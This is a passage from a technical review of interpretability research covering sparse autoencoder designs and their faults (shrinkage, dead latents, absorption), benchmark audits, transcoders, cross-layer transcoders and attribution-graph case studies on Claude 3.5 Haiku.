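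To compute the answers, the network's weights must also specify the order of the ANDs in the list. For a million ANDs, this takes about 18 million bits. A network with a fixed number of layers, each with m × m weights of limited precision, holds on the order of m² bits, so it needs a width of at least about 4,300, again up to a constant. Adler and Shavit also constructed networks that come close to this limit when at most two inputs are active. In general, m neurons can compute at most on the order of m²/log m such outputs, while m dimensions can store exponentially many.

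This limit still allows far more outputs than neurons. It applies to designs that must be able to produce any order of the list, and a single fixed task may need less. Hänni and colleagues (2024), for example, constructed a layer that computes the AND of every pair of inputs. Each neuron is connected to a random set of inputs and fires if at least two of them are active. Averaging the neurons connected to both inputs in a pair approximates their AND. Other active inputs can also activate some of these neurons by chance, but averaging over many neurons keeps the error small. The guarantee holds only for very large networks. With a million inputs that each have their own dimension, one factor in the required width is alone about 25 billion.

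Hänni and colleagues also showed that a wide enough layer with suitable random weights makes all these ANDs readable. A classifier that finds the AND of two features in a trained model may therefore be detecting something that training didn't produce and later layers don't use. Only an intervention that changes the model's behaviour can show that the model uses the AND.

### The dispute over compressed computation

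Constructed networks do not show that training finds such solutions. Braun and colleagues (2025) seemed to have a trained example, which they called compressed computation. Their network had 50 ReLU neurons and had to output ReLU(x) for each of 100 sparse features. Its loss was lower than if it had handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the others, so they concluded that it was computing more functions than it had neurons. Shi and colleagues trace the dispute that followed.

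Bhagat and colleagues (2026) found another source for the advantage. The network received its features through a fixed random matrix, whose directions overlapped slightly, and a residual connection carried these overlaps to the output, so the neurons were learning ReLU(x) plus a small linear mixture of all the features. When Bhagat and colleagues removed the mixture, the advantage disappeared, even if they started from a network that had already learned the original task. The advantage is therefore poor evidence for computation in superposition. However, their curves come from single training runs, and they did not fully explain how the network used the mixture.

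Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then removed the residual connection and trained networks on the clean task. With squared error, the network again computed half the features and dropped the rest. With higher powers of the error, it spread its mistakes almost evenly over all 100 features. To see why the power matters, suppose a network can either get half its outputs right and miss the others by 1, or miss every output by 0.75. The uneven solution has the lower average squared error (0.5 versus 0.56), but the even one has the lower average fourth power (0.32 versus 0.5).

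In the network trained on the fourth power of the error, each feature used 5 to 7 neurons and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. When the researchers moved one feature's pattern of activity to the neurons of another, the network's strongest output switched to the other feature in every pair they tested. This is much better evidence that a trained network can compute in superposition, although this network's outputs were on average about a fifth too small. Language models train on cross-entropy, so we can't predict what they learn from the success with the fourth power or the failure with squared error.

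## Why so many kinds of sparse autoencoder were built

The sparse autoencoders of 2023 combined a ReLU encoder with an L1 penalty. Researchers soon found several faults in this combination, and most later designs change one part of it to fix a single fault. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) lists ten such proposals from 2024 alone.

### Shrinkage

The L1 penalty makes active latents read too low, as in the earlier example of a latent that read 1.5 instead of 2. In general, a latent that has to reproduce a number x takes the value a that minimises

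(x − a)² + λa

The derivative with respect to a is −2(x − a) + λ, which is zero at a = x − λ/2. The latent's activation is therefore too low by λ/2 for any feature stronger than λ/2, and weaker features do not activate it. With λ = 1, a feature of strength 10 produces an activation of 9.5, while one of strength 0.6 produces only 0.1. Researchers call this effect shrinkage.

An encoder has to decide which latents are active and also estimate how active they are. The penalty is needed for the decision but distorts the estimate. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, separated the two. If zᵢ is the encoder's reading for latent i, a Gated autoencoder computes

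fᵢ = ReLU(rᵢzᵢ + mᵢ) if zᵢ + gᵢ > 0, and fᵢ = 0 otherwise

The bias gᵢ determines when the latent is active, and rᵢ and mᵢ determine its value. The L1 penalty applies only to the gate reading zᵢ + gᵢ. Because the gate is a step function, the main reconstruction error gives no gradient for training it. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore added a second error term, which measures how well the gate readings reconstruct the activation through a frozen copy of the decoder. This term keeps the penalty from closing every gate.

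Researchers tested the Gated autoencoder on Pythia-2.8B, Gemma-7B and a one-layer model. Its reconstructions were no longer systematically too small, and at many sites it needed only about half as many active latents as an ordinary autoencoder for the same fidelity. The Gated design takes more computation to train, so the ordinary autoencoders had dictionaries 50 per cent wider to make the comparison fair.

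Correcting the values explains little of this gain, most of which apparently came from better directions. When the researchers froze an ordinary autoencoder's directions and learned only a new scale and offset for each latent, shrinkage disappeared but most of the gap in fidelity remained.

*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) proposed a simpler design, the JumpReLU autoencoder, which has a threshold for each latent. It leaves readings above the threshold unchanged and sets the rest to zero. In the earlier interference example, the ReLU encoder's negative bias removed a false signal of 0.2 but also reduced a true signal of 0.5 to 0.38. A threshold of 0.3 removes the 0.2 and leaves the 0.5 unchanged, though it also removes any true signal below 0.3.

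The JumpReLU loss adds a fixed penalty λ for each active latent, so it penalises L0 directly. When a latent has to reproduce a value x, staying at zero adds x² to the loss and taking the value x adds λ. The latent should therefore take its full value whenever x is above √λ. Training the threshold is difficult because a tiny change in it affects almost no inputs, so the computed gradient is zero. The average loss does change, since some pre-activations lie close to the threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate this change from the pre-activations in a narrow window around the threshold.

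On Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU autoencoders reconstructed activations more accurately than Gated ones at the same L0. The JumpReLU team called its design a "mild improvement" on existing methods, and Google DeepMind used it for Gemma Scope. The design produces a few latents that are active on more than a tenth of all tokens, and these tend to be hard to interpret. In a dictionary of about 131,000 latents, fewer than 80 (less than 0.06 per cent) were this active. But 80 such latents would account for at least eight of those active on an average token.

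### Dead latents and control of sparsity

With an L1 penalty, researchers choose λ and learn the resulting L0 only after training. TopK autoencoders, which OpenAI used for its GPT-4 dictionary, let them set L0 directly. The encoder computes an activation for every latent, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero. Because there is no L1 penalty, the activations it keeps do not shrink.

A latent that never reaches the top k gets no gradient and stays dead. Shi and colleagues report that up to 90 per cent of latents died in wide dictionaries without countermeasures. OpenAI's main remedy was an auxiliary loss that, at each training step, trains the dead latents with the largest readings to reproduce the part of the activation that the live latents failed to reconstruct.

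OpenAI also started training with each latent's encoder and decoder pointing in the same direction. With both measures, only 7 per cent of 16 million latents were dead. In Anthropic's largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, about 65 per cent were dead, though that dictionary was larger and was trained on a different language model.

The L1 penalty does not make dead latents inevitable. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), OpenAI reported that its ReLU comparison models generally had no more dead latents than its TopK models. Google DeepMind compared two remedies for dead latents in 2024 and found that periodically resetting them worked better than "ghost grads", an auxiliary loss from Anthropic. Ghost grads became competitive once the team multiplied the loss by the proportion of latents that were dead. Training details can therefore matter as much as the activation function,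 which makes it hard to attribute a low number of dead latents to a particular design.

Another limitation of TopK is that it uses the same number of latents for a comma as for a word in a dense legal argument. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima et al., 2025) used a variant called BatchTopK, which fixes only the average number of latents per token. In a batch of B tokens, it keeps the B × k largest readings, whichever tokens they belong to. Suppose k is 2 and a batch has two tokens, one with readings of 9, 8, 7 and 1 and the other with 3, 2, 1 and 0. BatchTopK keeps 9, 8, 7 and 3, so the first token gets three latents and the second gets one. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the ranking, so a token's latents don't depend on the rest of the batch.

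### Absorption

Absorption is harder to fix because it lowers the training loss, so better training does not remove it. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) identified it by prompting Gemma-2-2B for the first letter of a word and looking for the Gemma Scope latents that carry this information.

In one dictionary, latent 6510 seemed to mean "starts with S". It was active on most words beginning with S but not on "short", although the model can identify that word's first letter. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", was active instead.

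Chanin and colleagues had also trained a linear classifier to find the "starts with S" direction. Latent 1085, the "short" latent, had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with this direction, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But it was about five times as active on "short" as latent 6510 typically was on other S words, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the residual stream. Setting latent 1085 to zero hurt the model's answer far more than removing any other latent. This effect was no longer significant when the researchers first removed the "starts with S" component from latent 1085's direction, which showed that the latent had absorbed the general feature.

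Absorption lowers the loss for the same reason that one diagonal direction had a lower loss than two separate ones in the earlier dictionary learning example. Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and t the direction for the rest of what the model represents about "short", where s and t are perpendicular unit vectors. The activation for "short" is s + t. Using separate latents for s and t gives an L1 penalty of 2λ, while using a single latent with direction (s + t)/√2 gives a penalty of only 1.41λ. Reconstruction is perfect either way, and the loss on other S words doesn't change.

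The remedies for shrinkage do not help with absorption. Absorption reduces the L1 sparsity penalty for "short" by 29 per cent, but it halves a direct L0 penalty because one latent is active instead of two.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed the explanation with four artificial features at right angles in 50 dimensions. An autoencoder with four latents recovered them perfectly when the features occurred independently. When the researchers changed the data so that one feature could be active only if a more general one was, the general feature's latent stopped activating whenever the specific feature was active.

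This example contains no superposition, since there are far fewer features than dimensions. The features are linear, one-dimensional and sparse, and the dictionary has the right number of latents. The autoencoder learns wrong latents only because the features are not independent. Independence is one of the five idealizations it took from the toy model.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones. Changing the width or sparsity at best reduced absorption. This is a problem for anyone using latents as detectors, because the examples that activate a latent most strongly don't show where it fails to activate. A "deception" latent could look right in every passage a researcher reads and still miss a kind of deception that has its own latent.

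The same pressure for sparsity causes two other distortions. In feature splitting, several specific latents replace a general one, such as separate latents for words starting with uppercase and lowercase L. This can be harmless, because the pieces are easy to find and combine. In feature composition, properties that vary independently share a latent, such as one for "red triangle" instead of one for "red" and one for "triangle". All of these distortions tend to get worse in larger dictionaries. For a small model trained on children's stories, Bussmann and colleagues found that a dictionary of 300 latents had one for female words, which responded to "she", "girl" and "Lily". In a dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding latent no longer responded to "Lily", which had its own latent.

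### Nested dictionaries and hedging

To counter absorption, Bussmann and colleagues trained dictionaries inside one another, like the Russian dolls after which they named the design. A Matryoshka autoencoder has one list of latents, and its first few have to reconstruct the activation without help from the rest. So does a longer initial section, and so on up to the whole list. The loss adds up the errors:

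L = Σₘ ‖x − x̂₍ₘ₎‖²

Here x̂₍ₘ₎ is the reconstruction from the first m latents, and the sum runs over the chosen section lengths. The full training loss also includes an auxiliary term for dead latents.

General latents are useful on many inputs, so they tend to appear early in the list. Suppose the "starts with S" latent is in the first section and the "short" latent is in a later one. On the word "short", the first section's squared error is 1 if the S latent is active and 2 if it is not. Absorption still reduces the number of active latents by one, but it now increases the error.

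When trained on artificial features arranged in a tree, an ordinary autoencoder absorbed the general features, while a Matryoshka autoencoder recovered directions close to the true ones. On Gemma-2-2B, the Matryoshka autoencoder reduced the measured rate of first-letter absorption from 0.49 to 0.05 at the same sparsity, but its explained variance was two percentage points lower.

The benefit depends on features forming the kind of hierarchy that nesting assumes. Shi and colleagues note that Matryoshka autoencoders did no better than other designs on models of board games, where researchers can check latents against known properties of the board. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nesting does not guarantee the same useful latents across training runs or sparsity levels.

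Small dictionaries have a further problem called hedging. If a dictionary is too small to have separate latents for two features that tend to occur together, a latent for one may include part of the other. Suppose a single latent covers all words that start with S, and half of them are short. Let s be the "starts with S" direction and t the "short" direction. Ignoring biases and penalties, the direction with the lowest average error is 0.85s + 0.53t, which is about 32 degrees away from s. If only one S word in ten is short, the angle is about 6 degrees.

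The early sections of a Matryoshka autoencoder are deliberately small, so the design may reduce some absorption but increase hedging. Setting L0 too low can have a similar effect. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 finding by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso that too few active latents encourage mixtures of correlated features, while too many allow other kinds of mixture. If so, L0 affects both how much detail the autoencoder shows and whether its directions are correct.

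### Variance that the model does not use

All the designs described so far minimise the error in the reconstructed activations, regardless of how much that error affects the model's output. Suppose the variance along direction A is 100 times that along direction B, but only B affects later layers. The autoencoder would lower its loss more by capturing 2 per cent of the variance along A than by capturing all the variance along B.

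Braun and colleagues (2024), whose study Shi and colleagues review, instead trained autoencoders to preserve the language model's output. They put the reconstructed activations back into the model, ran the remaining layers and compared the resulting next-token probabilities with the original ones. Training minimised the KL divergence between the two, plus a sparsity penalty. Some versions also had to match the activations in later layers.

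In one case, an ordinary autoencoder had 593 latents clustered around a single high-variance direction, while an end-to-end version that was also trained to match later layers had two. The direction seemed to matter little, since replacing the activations along it with values from other inputs barely changed the model's output, except at the first token. At the same L0, end-to-end autoencoders raised the model's loss less than 45 per cent as much as ordinary ones did.

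Autoencoders trained on the output alone learned different latents from different random starts, and their reconstructed activations could lead to the right output by a different computation in the later layers. End-to-end training also gives up the advantage Bricken and colleagues had pointed out, since a latent's effect on the output is no longer an independent test of its meaning.

### Later variants

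Several designs from 2025 and 2026 drop other assumptions. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) uses an encoder based on matching pursuit, an older algorithm that selects the best-matching direction, subtracts its contribution and repeats this on what remains. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) groups several coordinates to represent features that need more than one dimension.

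*SynthSAEBench* (2026) tests such designs on artificial activations with 16,384 known features, many of them in hierarchies. Matching-pursuit encoders reconstructed these activations well but did poorly at finding the features. Shi and colleagues explain that the encoders used overlaps between the true directions to reduce the error. Dead latents were also still a problem at an L0 of 15, where BatchTopK and especially Matryoshka autoencoders had many latents that were almost never active, even with the auxiliary loss.

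| Defect | Fix | Measured gain | Remaining cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinkage | Gated: separate the decision to activate from the value | About half the L0 at similar fidelity, at many sites | 50% more computation per training step |
| Shrinkage | JumpReLU: a threshold for each latent and a charge on L0 | Better fidelity than Gated at the same L0 | A few very frequent latents that are hard to interpret |
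| Dead latents and indirect control of L0 | TopK with an auxiliary loss | Dead latents held to 7% of 16 million, against up to 90% in wide dictionaries without countermeasures | The same number of latents for every token |
| Fixed number of latents per token | BatchTopK | L0 can vary from token to token around a set average | Absorption remains |
| Absorption | Matryoshka: nested dictionaries | First-letter absorption down from 0.49 to 0.05 | Two points of explained variance; an assumed hierarchy |
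| Variance the model does not use | End-to-end training | Two latents instead of 593 in one cluster | Training on outputs alone gives different latents on each run |
| Hierarchical features | Matching-pursuit encoder | Accurate reconstruction | Poor recovery of known features |

### Normal science and its yardstick

In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, Sharkey describes shrinkage as an anomaly that set off a "flurry of work" on solutions. He places this work in Kuhn's phase of normal science. Most of the 2024 papers fit that description well. Their authors agreed on the problem, accepted that the solution was a better sparse dictionary, and judged success by the same test.

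Researchers usually tested a design by training several autoencoders at different levels of L0 and plotting how accurately each one reconstructed the activations. A new design counted as an improvement if its curve lay above those of the other designs. Nobody knew a language model's true features, but this shared test at least let different groups compare their results.

Many papers measured accuracy as Bricken and colleagues had, by the share of the loss recovered:

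(H₀ − H*)/(H₀ − H)

H is the language model's normal loss, H* is its loss when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the activations, and H₀ is its loss when the activations are set to zero. This score can make an autoencoder look better than it is, because setting activations to zero often raises the loss greatly. If the three losses are 3, 3.35 and 10, the autoencoder recovers 95 per cent of the loss, but the model's perplexity rises by 42 per cent. Some researchers use average activations instead of zeros, so their scores aren't comparable with scores based on zeros.

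Karvonen and colleagues point out that an autoencoder with an unlimited dictionary could give every possible activation its own latent. It would reconstruct activations perfectly with an L0 of 1, but its latents would explain nothing. They write that the trade-off between sparsity and fidelity had dominated the development of new designs, while results on interpretability were often inconclusive or secondary.

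### Whether better scores meant better latents

In an early check of interpretability in the Gated study, raters judged 342 latents as interpretable, maybe interpretable or not interpretable. They did not know which design each latent came from, though the blinding was incomplete for one group of latents. On a scale from 0 to 2, Gated latents averaged 0.13 points higher, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.26, and a test for an improvement gave p = 0.06. The Gated design halved L0 at many sites with no clear gain or loss in interpretability, so at those sites a researcher had half as many active latents to read for the same accuracy.

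In the JumpReLU study, five raters judged 405 latents and similarly found those from JumpReLU, Gated and TopK autoencoders about equally interpretable. Automated scores varied slightly between designs, but much more among latents of the same design.

Board-game models allow a more direct test of autoencoders because researchers know many of the properties these models should represent. Shi and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which Gated autoencoders recovered more of the model's loss than p-annealed ones, but the p-annealed latents matched the state of the board as well or better. Doubling the dictionary from 4,096 to 8,192 latents also improved the match, although the usual scores barely changed.

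SAEBench extended such comparisons to language models. Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M and scored them on eight measures. Some of these measures cover reconstruction, automated descriptions, absorption and how well a latent detects a labelled concept. Others test whether changing latents has only the intended effect. In RAVEL, for example, researchers edit the latents for "Paris" so that the model places the city in Japan, then check whether it still says French is spoken there.

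With 65,000 latents and an L0 between 40 and 200, Matryoshka autoencoders came first on five of the eight measures, although their reconstruction was middling. Increasing the number of latents from 4,000 to 65,000 improved reconstruction and automated interpretability for every design, but worsened absorption for every design except Matryoshka. Measuring reconstruction alone would therefore miss that many latents became less reliable in wider dictionaries.

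The new measures also had problems. Chanin (2026), who had helped write SAEBench, audited six of them in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* and recommended dropping two. The first, spurious correlation removal, tests, for example, whether removing gender latents stops a biased classifier from using gender to guess a profession. The second, targeted probe perturbation, tests whether removing the latents for one class affects only that class.

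When the tests removed 500 latents, both scores fell as autoencoders trained for longer, as if training made them worse. Chanin also built a dictionary from the true features of artificial data. This dictionary scored lower than 11 of 35 trained ones on spurious correlation removal at the test's standard setting.

Chanin then trained four slightly different Matryoshka autoencoders from three random starts each. Only seven of 34 scores differed reliably between the four versions, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several of the other 27, a different version scored best for each random start. Researchers who compare small design changes using a single training run may therefore be choosing between them by chance.

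The audit weakens the case for Matryoshka autoencoders but does not overturn it. Two of their five wins were on tests that the audit discredited. The autoencoders also led on RAVEL, whose main score held up well in the audit, and on absorption, which the audit did not cover.

### Cumulative progress or a polished proxy

This work was arguably cumulative. Several designs came to avoid shrinkage, a known fault, and OpenAI kept the share of dead latents small in a dictionary of 16 million. Later designs also reused parts of earlier ones. For example, a Gated autoencoder with shared encoder directions is equivalent to a JumpReLU autoencoder with a different training loss, and Matryoshka autoencoders use BatchTopK and OpenAI's auxiliary loss. The work on absorption followed the method of the 2022 paper, in that researchers reproduced the fault with a few known features, found a remedy in that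 setting and then tested it on a language model. Bussmann and colleagues conclude that simple changes in training can address faults many had considered fundamental.

The opposing case is that researchers spent much of their effort improving a measure only weakly connected to their goal. Absorption lowers L0 without harming reconstruction, so it improves the standard curve of reconstruction against L0. Matryoshka autoencoders look slightly worse on that curve, and anyone who relied on it alone would have rejected them. The curve did not always rank designs reliably, either. Shi and colleagues found that studies comparing Gated and TopK autoencoders used different dictionary widths, measures of fidelity and remedies for dead latents, and they know of no matched test of whether the gains from Gated and end-to-end training are additive. Few of the papers showed that a better curve made an autoencoder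 more useful for a task, and later comparisons with linear probes set a harder standard.

The criticism applies to some of this work more than the rest. Dead latents waste capacity and shrinkage distorts activation values, whatever one thinks a feature is, so removing them was worthwhile. But the trade-off curve between sparsity and reconstruction was a poor guide for judging whether latents had the right meaning. SAEBench shows that researchers noticed this and changed their tests, though only in 2025, and the new tests were noisy.

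Sharkey takes absorption, along with splitting, as a sign that sparsity is the wrong thing to optimise, whereas Bussmann and colleagues keep sparsity and add a preference for general latents. Their best evidence concerns the first letters of words, which researchers can label for the whole vocabulary. Nobody has a similarly complete set of labelled cases for deception, which they would need to show that a "deception" latent fires whenever it should.

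## Transcoders and the tracing of computation

A sparse autoencoder describes activations at one point in a language model. Autoencoders placed before and after an MLP layer would show which latents are active on each side, but not how the layer computes the second set from the first. Elhage and colleagues' safety plan also depended on understanding these connections, so from 2024 onward, researchers trained sparse networks to imitate what a layer computes.

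### Why two dictionaries do not explain the layer between them

A latent's direction usually combines many MLP neurons, and each neuron applies its own nonlinear function. Suppose one neuron computes ReLU(a + b − 1), where a and b are the values of two latents before the layer. Raising a from 0 to 1 has no effect on the neuron's output when b is 0, but raises it from 0 to 1 when b is 1. The effect of a on the neuron therefore depends on b, and a latent after the layer may depend on thousands of such neurons.

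*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the problem with a latent for Polish surnames. An experiment on one input might show that this latent activates a certain latent after the layer. Researchers still would not know whether English surnames also activate the later latent on other inputs, or whether Polish surnames sometimes fail to. Averaging over many inputs would not show how much the link mattered on any particular one.

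### The transcoder's objective

A transcoder has the same parts as a sparse autoencoder but a different target. If x is the vector that enters the MLP layer, the two losses are

autoencoder: ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

transcoder: ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

with z = ReLU(Ex + b) and TC(x) = Dz + c. Row eᵢ of E is the direction that latent i reads from the layer's input, and column dᵢ of D is the direction it adds to the output. A transcoder is thus an MLP layer itself, much wider than the original and mostly inactive, and researchers can run the model with the transcoder in the original layer's place. It keeps the toy model's assumptions that features are linear, one-dimensional and sparse.

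With transcoders in place of the MLP layers, no neurons stand between one latent and the next. On a given token, latent i in one layer adds

zᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

to the reading of latent j in a later layer, before j's own ReLU. The activation zᵢ depends on the input. The dot product dᵢ · eⱼ does not change after training, so it describes the link on every input. If it is 0.5 and zᵢ is 4, latent i adds 2 to the reading. If zᵢ is 0, it adds nothing. When an attention head carries the signal from another token, the contribution also depends on how strongly the head attends to that token.

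Researchers can use the fixed part to study a latent without running the model on any text. The dot product of the latent's encoder direction with each token's embedding shows which tokens would activate it most. For one latent in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the top tokens included "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski".

Dunefsky and colleagues tested how much a latent's connections to earlier latents reveal about its meaning. They picked latents at random from a later layer and guessed what each one responds to without seeing any of the text that activated it. One latent received input from latents for semicolons, years, surnames and an opening bracket. They guessed that it responds to semicolons between citations, and the text that activated it most strongly confirmed this. This test is stricter than reading the text first, because a faulty account of the connections would probably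 have led to a wrong guess. It covered only a few latents, though, and the researchers say a more systematic analysis would have strengthened their results.

They also returned to a known circuit in GPT-2 small. After "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", the model has to choose a number above 37. When the researchers kept only a small number of units in the most important MLP layer, transcoder latents preserved this ability better than neurons did. Adding the 24th latent made performance drop sharply, apparently because it raised the score of every year equally.

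### Comparisons with sparse autoencoders

In a blind comparison on Pythia-410M, Dunefsky and colleagues judged 41 of 50 transcoder latents interpretable, compared with 38 of 50 autoencoder latents, a difference small enough to be chance. Among the interpretable latents, 16 from the autoencoder and 6 from the transcoder seemed to respond to a single token regardless of context. On three models, transcoders preserved the model's predictions at least as well as autoencoders did at the same sparsity. But the researchers tuned the learning rate on transcoders, which may have put the autoencoders at a disadvantage.

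Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, found a larger difference. They also proposed the skip transcoder, which adds a linear shortcut from input to output:

f(x) = W₂ TopK(W₁x + b₁) + Sx + b₂

The matrix S handles the nearly linear part of the layer, so the latents don't have to. To score each latent, a language model used an automatically written description of it to judge which of 100 passages activated it. Half of the passages activated the latent. All the results below are for networks with 32 active latents per token.

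| Model | Sparse network | Correct judgements | Rise in the model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | Autoencoder | 70.2% | 1.10% |
| Pythia-160M | Transcoder | 78.7% | 1.23% |
| Pythia-160M | Skip transcoder | 80.9% | 0.73% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Autoencoder | 75.8% | 1.60% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Skip transcoder | 79.6% | 0.53% |

The plain transcoder's latents were easier to describe than the autoencoder's, but it preserved the model's predictions slightly less well. With 64 active latents, the transcoder raised the loss by 1.46 per cent, compared with 0.79 per cent for the autoencoder. Skip transcoders therefore owe their better fidelity to the linear shortcut, which has no latents to interpret. Paulo and colleagues left analysis of the shortcut to future work. They recommended that researchers stop training autoencoders on MLP outputs and use transcoders instead, preferably with the shortcut.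 Absorption was about as common in transcoders as in autoencoders, as expected given that both are under the same pressure for sparsity.

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) compares transcoders with autoencoders on models where the right answer is known, because each MLP layer's output is built as a sparse sum of vectors from a fixed list. The transcoder did better on every measure at each sparsity level, including with BatchTopK and Matryoshka versions, even though its task should be harder. It has to predict the layer's output from the layer's input, while the autoencoder is given the output it has to reconstruct and could represent the list exactly. This suggests that training a sparse network to imitate the computation helps it find the right units, at least when the layer really does have a few active units per input.

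### Crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders

A feature can stay in the residual stream for many layers, so dictionaries trained separately on each layer learn it repeatedly. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) proposed a single set of latents that reconstructs several layers at once, with a separate decoder for each layer. Yun and colleagues had earlier learned one dictionary for all of BERT's layers for the same reason.

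A crosscoder can also reconstruct the activations of two models, such as a model before and after fine-tuning, to find what only one of them represents. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, found that the latents exclusive to one model tend to be more polysemantic and more often active than shared ones, so the latents of most interest are also the hardest to interpret.

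Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, combined the crosscoder with the transcoder. In their cross-layer transcoder, each latent reads from one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. If aₗ is the list of latent activations in layer l and xₗ is the residual stream there, then

aₗ = JumpReLU(Eₗxₗ)

ŷₗ = D₁→ₗa₁ + D₂→ₗa₂ + … + Dₗ→ₗaₗ

where ŷₗ is the reconstruction of layer l's MLP output. Training minimises the squared errors of all layers together, plus a sparsity penalty. The penalty on each latent levels off at λ, however strongly it is active and however many layers it writes to.

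The researchers trained one version with 10 million latents on an 18-layer research model and another with 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. The first averaged 88 active latents per token, with a reconstruction error of about 11.5 per cent, and the second averaged 235, with an error of about 21.7 per cent.

Cross-layer transcoders, whose latents write to several layers, give shorter explanations than separate transcoders for each layer. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the separate transcoders produced a path of seven latents that all represented Copenhagen. The cross-layer transcoder replaced them with latents in the first layer.

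Ameisen and colleagues replaced every MLP layer of the 18-layer model with transcoder latents. On test prompts where the original model predicted the correct next token with a probability below 80 per cent, the resulting model's top prediction matched the original's half the time. This rate of mismatch makes the replacement an unreliable guide to any single output, so they correct its errors separately for each prompt they study.

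### How to build an attribution graph

An attribution graph shows which latents contributed to one output on one prompt, and how strongly. Ameisen and colleagues build it as follows:

1. They run the original model on the prompt and record its activations.
2. They replace the MLP layers with latents. At each layer and token, they add back whatever the latents failed to reproduce, as a constant called an error node. The outputs now match the original's exactly.
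3. They freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, and the factors that rescale vectors between layers. Apart from the latents' thresholds, everything left is linear.
4. They draw a node for each input token, active latent, error and likely output token.
5. They compute an edge from each node to every later node it affects directly. For a latent, the edge is its activation times a weight that adds up all linear paths through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. The edges into a latent sum to its reading before the threshold.
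6. They prune the graph, because even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. They turn the edges into each node into shares that add up to 1, multiply the shares along every path to the output, and add up the paths. A latent that supplies half the input of another, which in turn supplies 0.4 of the output's, has an influence of 0.2 by that path. Keeping the nodes responsible for about 80 per cent of the influence leaves roughly a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500.
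7. They label the remaining latents and group those with similar roles by hand.

The grouping is necessary because latents are often narrower than the concepts researchers care about. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no latent that was active on all of them. Larger dictionaries had even more specialised latents. No automatic grouping method worked well enough to replace human judgement.

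Error nodes have no incoming edges, so the computation can't be traced back past them. In the graph for a sentence that ends in "telephone", 61 per cent of the influence on the output came from the words of the prompt through latents. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the figure was 37 per cent.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completed with "Austin". The model might have worked out the state first or memorised a similar sentence.

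In the graph, latents for Dallas activated latents for Texas. The Texas latents, together with latents that prepare the model to name a capital, activated latents that make it say "Austin". The graph also had a direct path from Dallas to Austin. According to the graph, then, the model both reasoned in two steps and used a shortcut.

After labelling and grouping the latents, the researchers tested this account on Haiku itself. Suppressing the Dallas latents weakened the Texas ones but hardly affected those for naming a capital, and the model named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the latents for naming a capital, the model gave answers that were not capitals. They then replaced the Texas latents with the California ones from a matching prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

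The swap is the strongest evidence for the intermediate step because it changed the answer to a specific one that the researchers could predict. Changes in other latents are weaker evidence because the experiments hold the MLP outputs fixed up to a chosen layer, which forces some direct effects that the graph predicts to appear, whatever Haiku would normally do. To change the output, the researchers often had to push latents to negative multiples of their original values instead of setting them to zero. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this is because the latents capture only part of each mechanism.

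For the sum 36 + 59, Haiku's graph showed one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the answer. Suppressing the latents for numbers ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 and 9 in the last place. By the same logic, suppressing the latents for 9 should have given 92, but the answer was 91. The graph correctly predicted which part of the answer would change, but not always the new digit.

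Ameisen and colleagues could check the meaning of the addition latents on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. The check showed that they had mislabelled several latents when they relied on text examples alone. One latent that seemed to mean "the sum ends in 5" responded only when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9. No such complete check exists for a concept like "harmful request".

### How often the method works

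Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They add that the published examples are successes and that even these capture only a small part of what the model does. The estimate is their impression, since nobody has defined what counts as a usable explanation.

Frozen attention patterns explain many of the failures. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph shows that the model outputs "Sally" because the word occurred earlier. It omits how the model found that word, which was by attending to what followed the earlier "Aunt". On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list but doesn't show why the model chose it.

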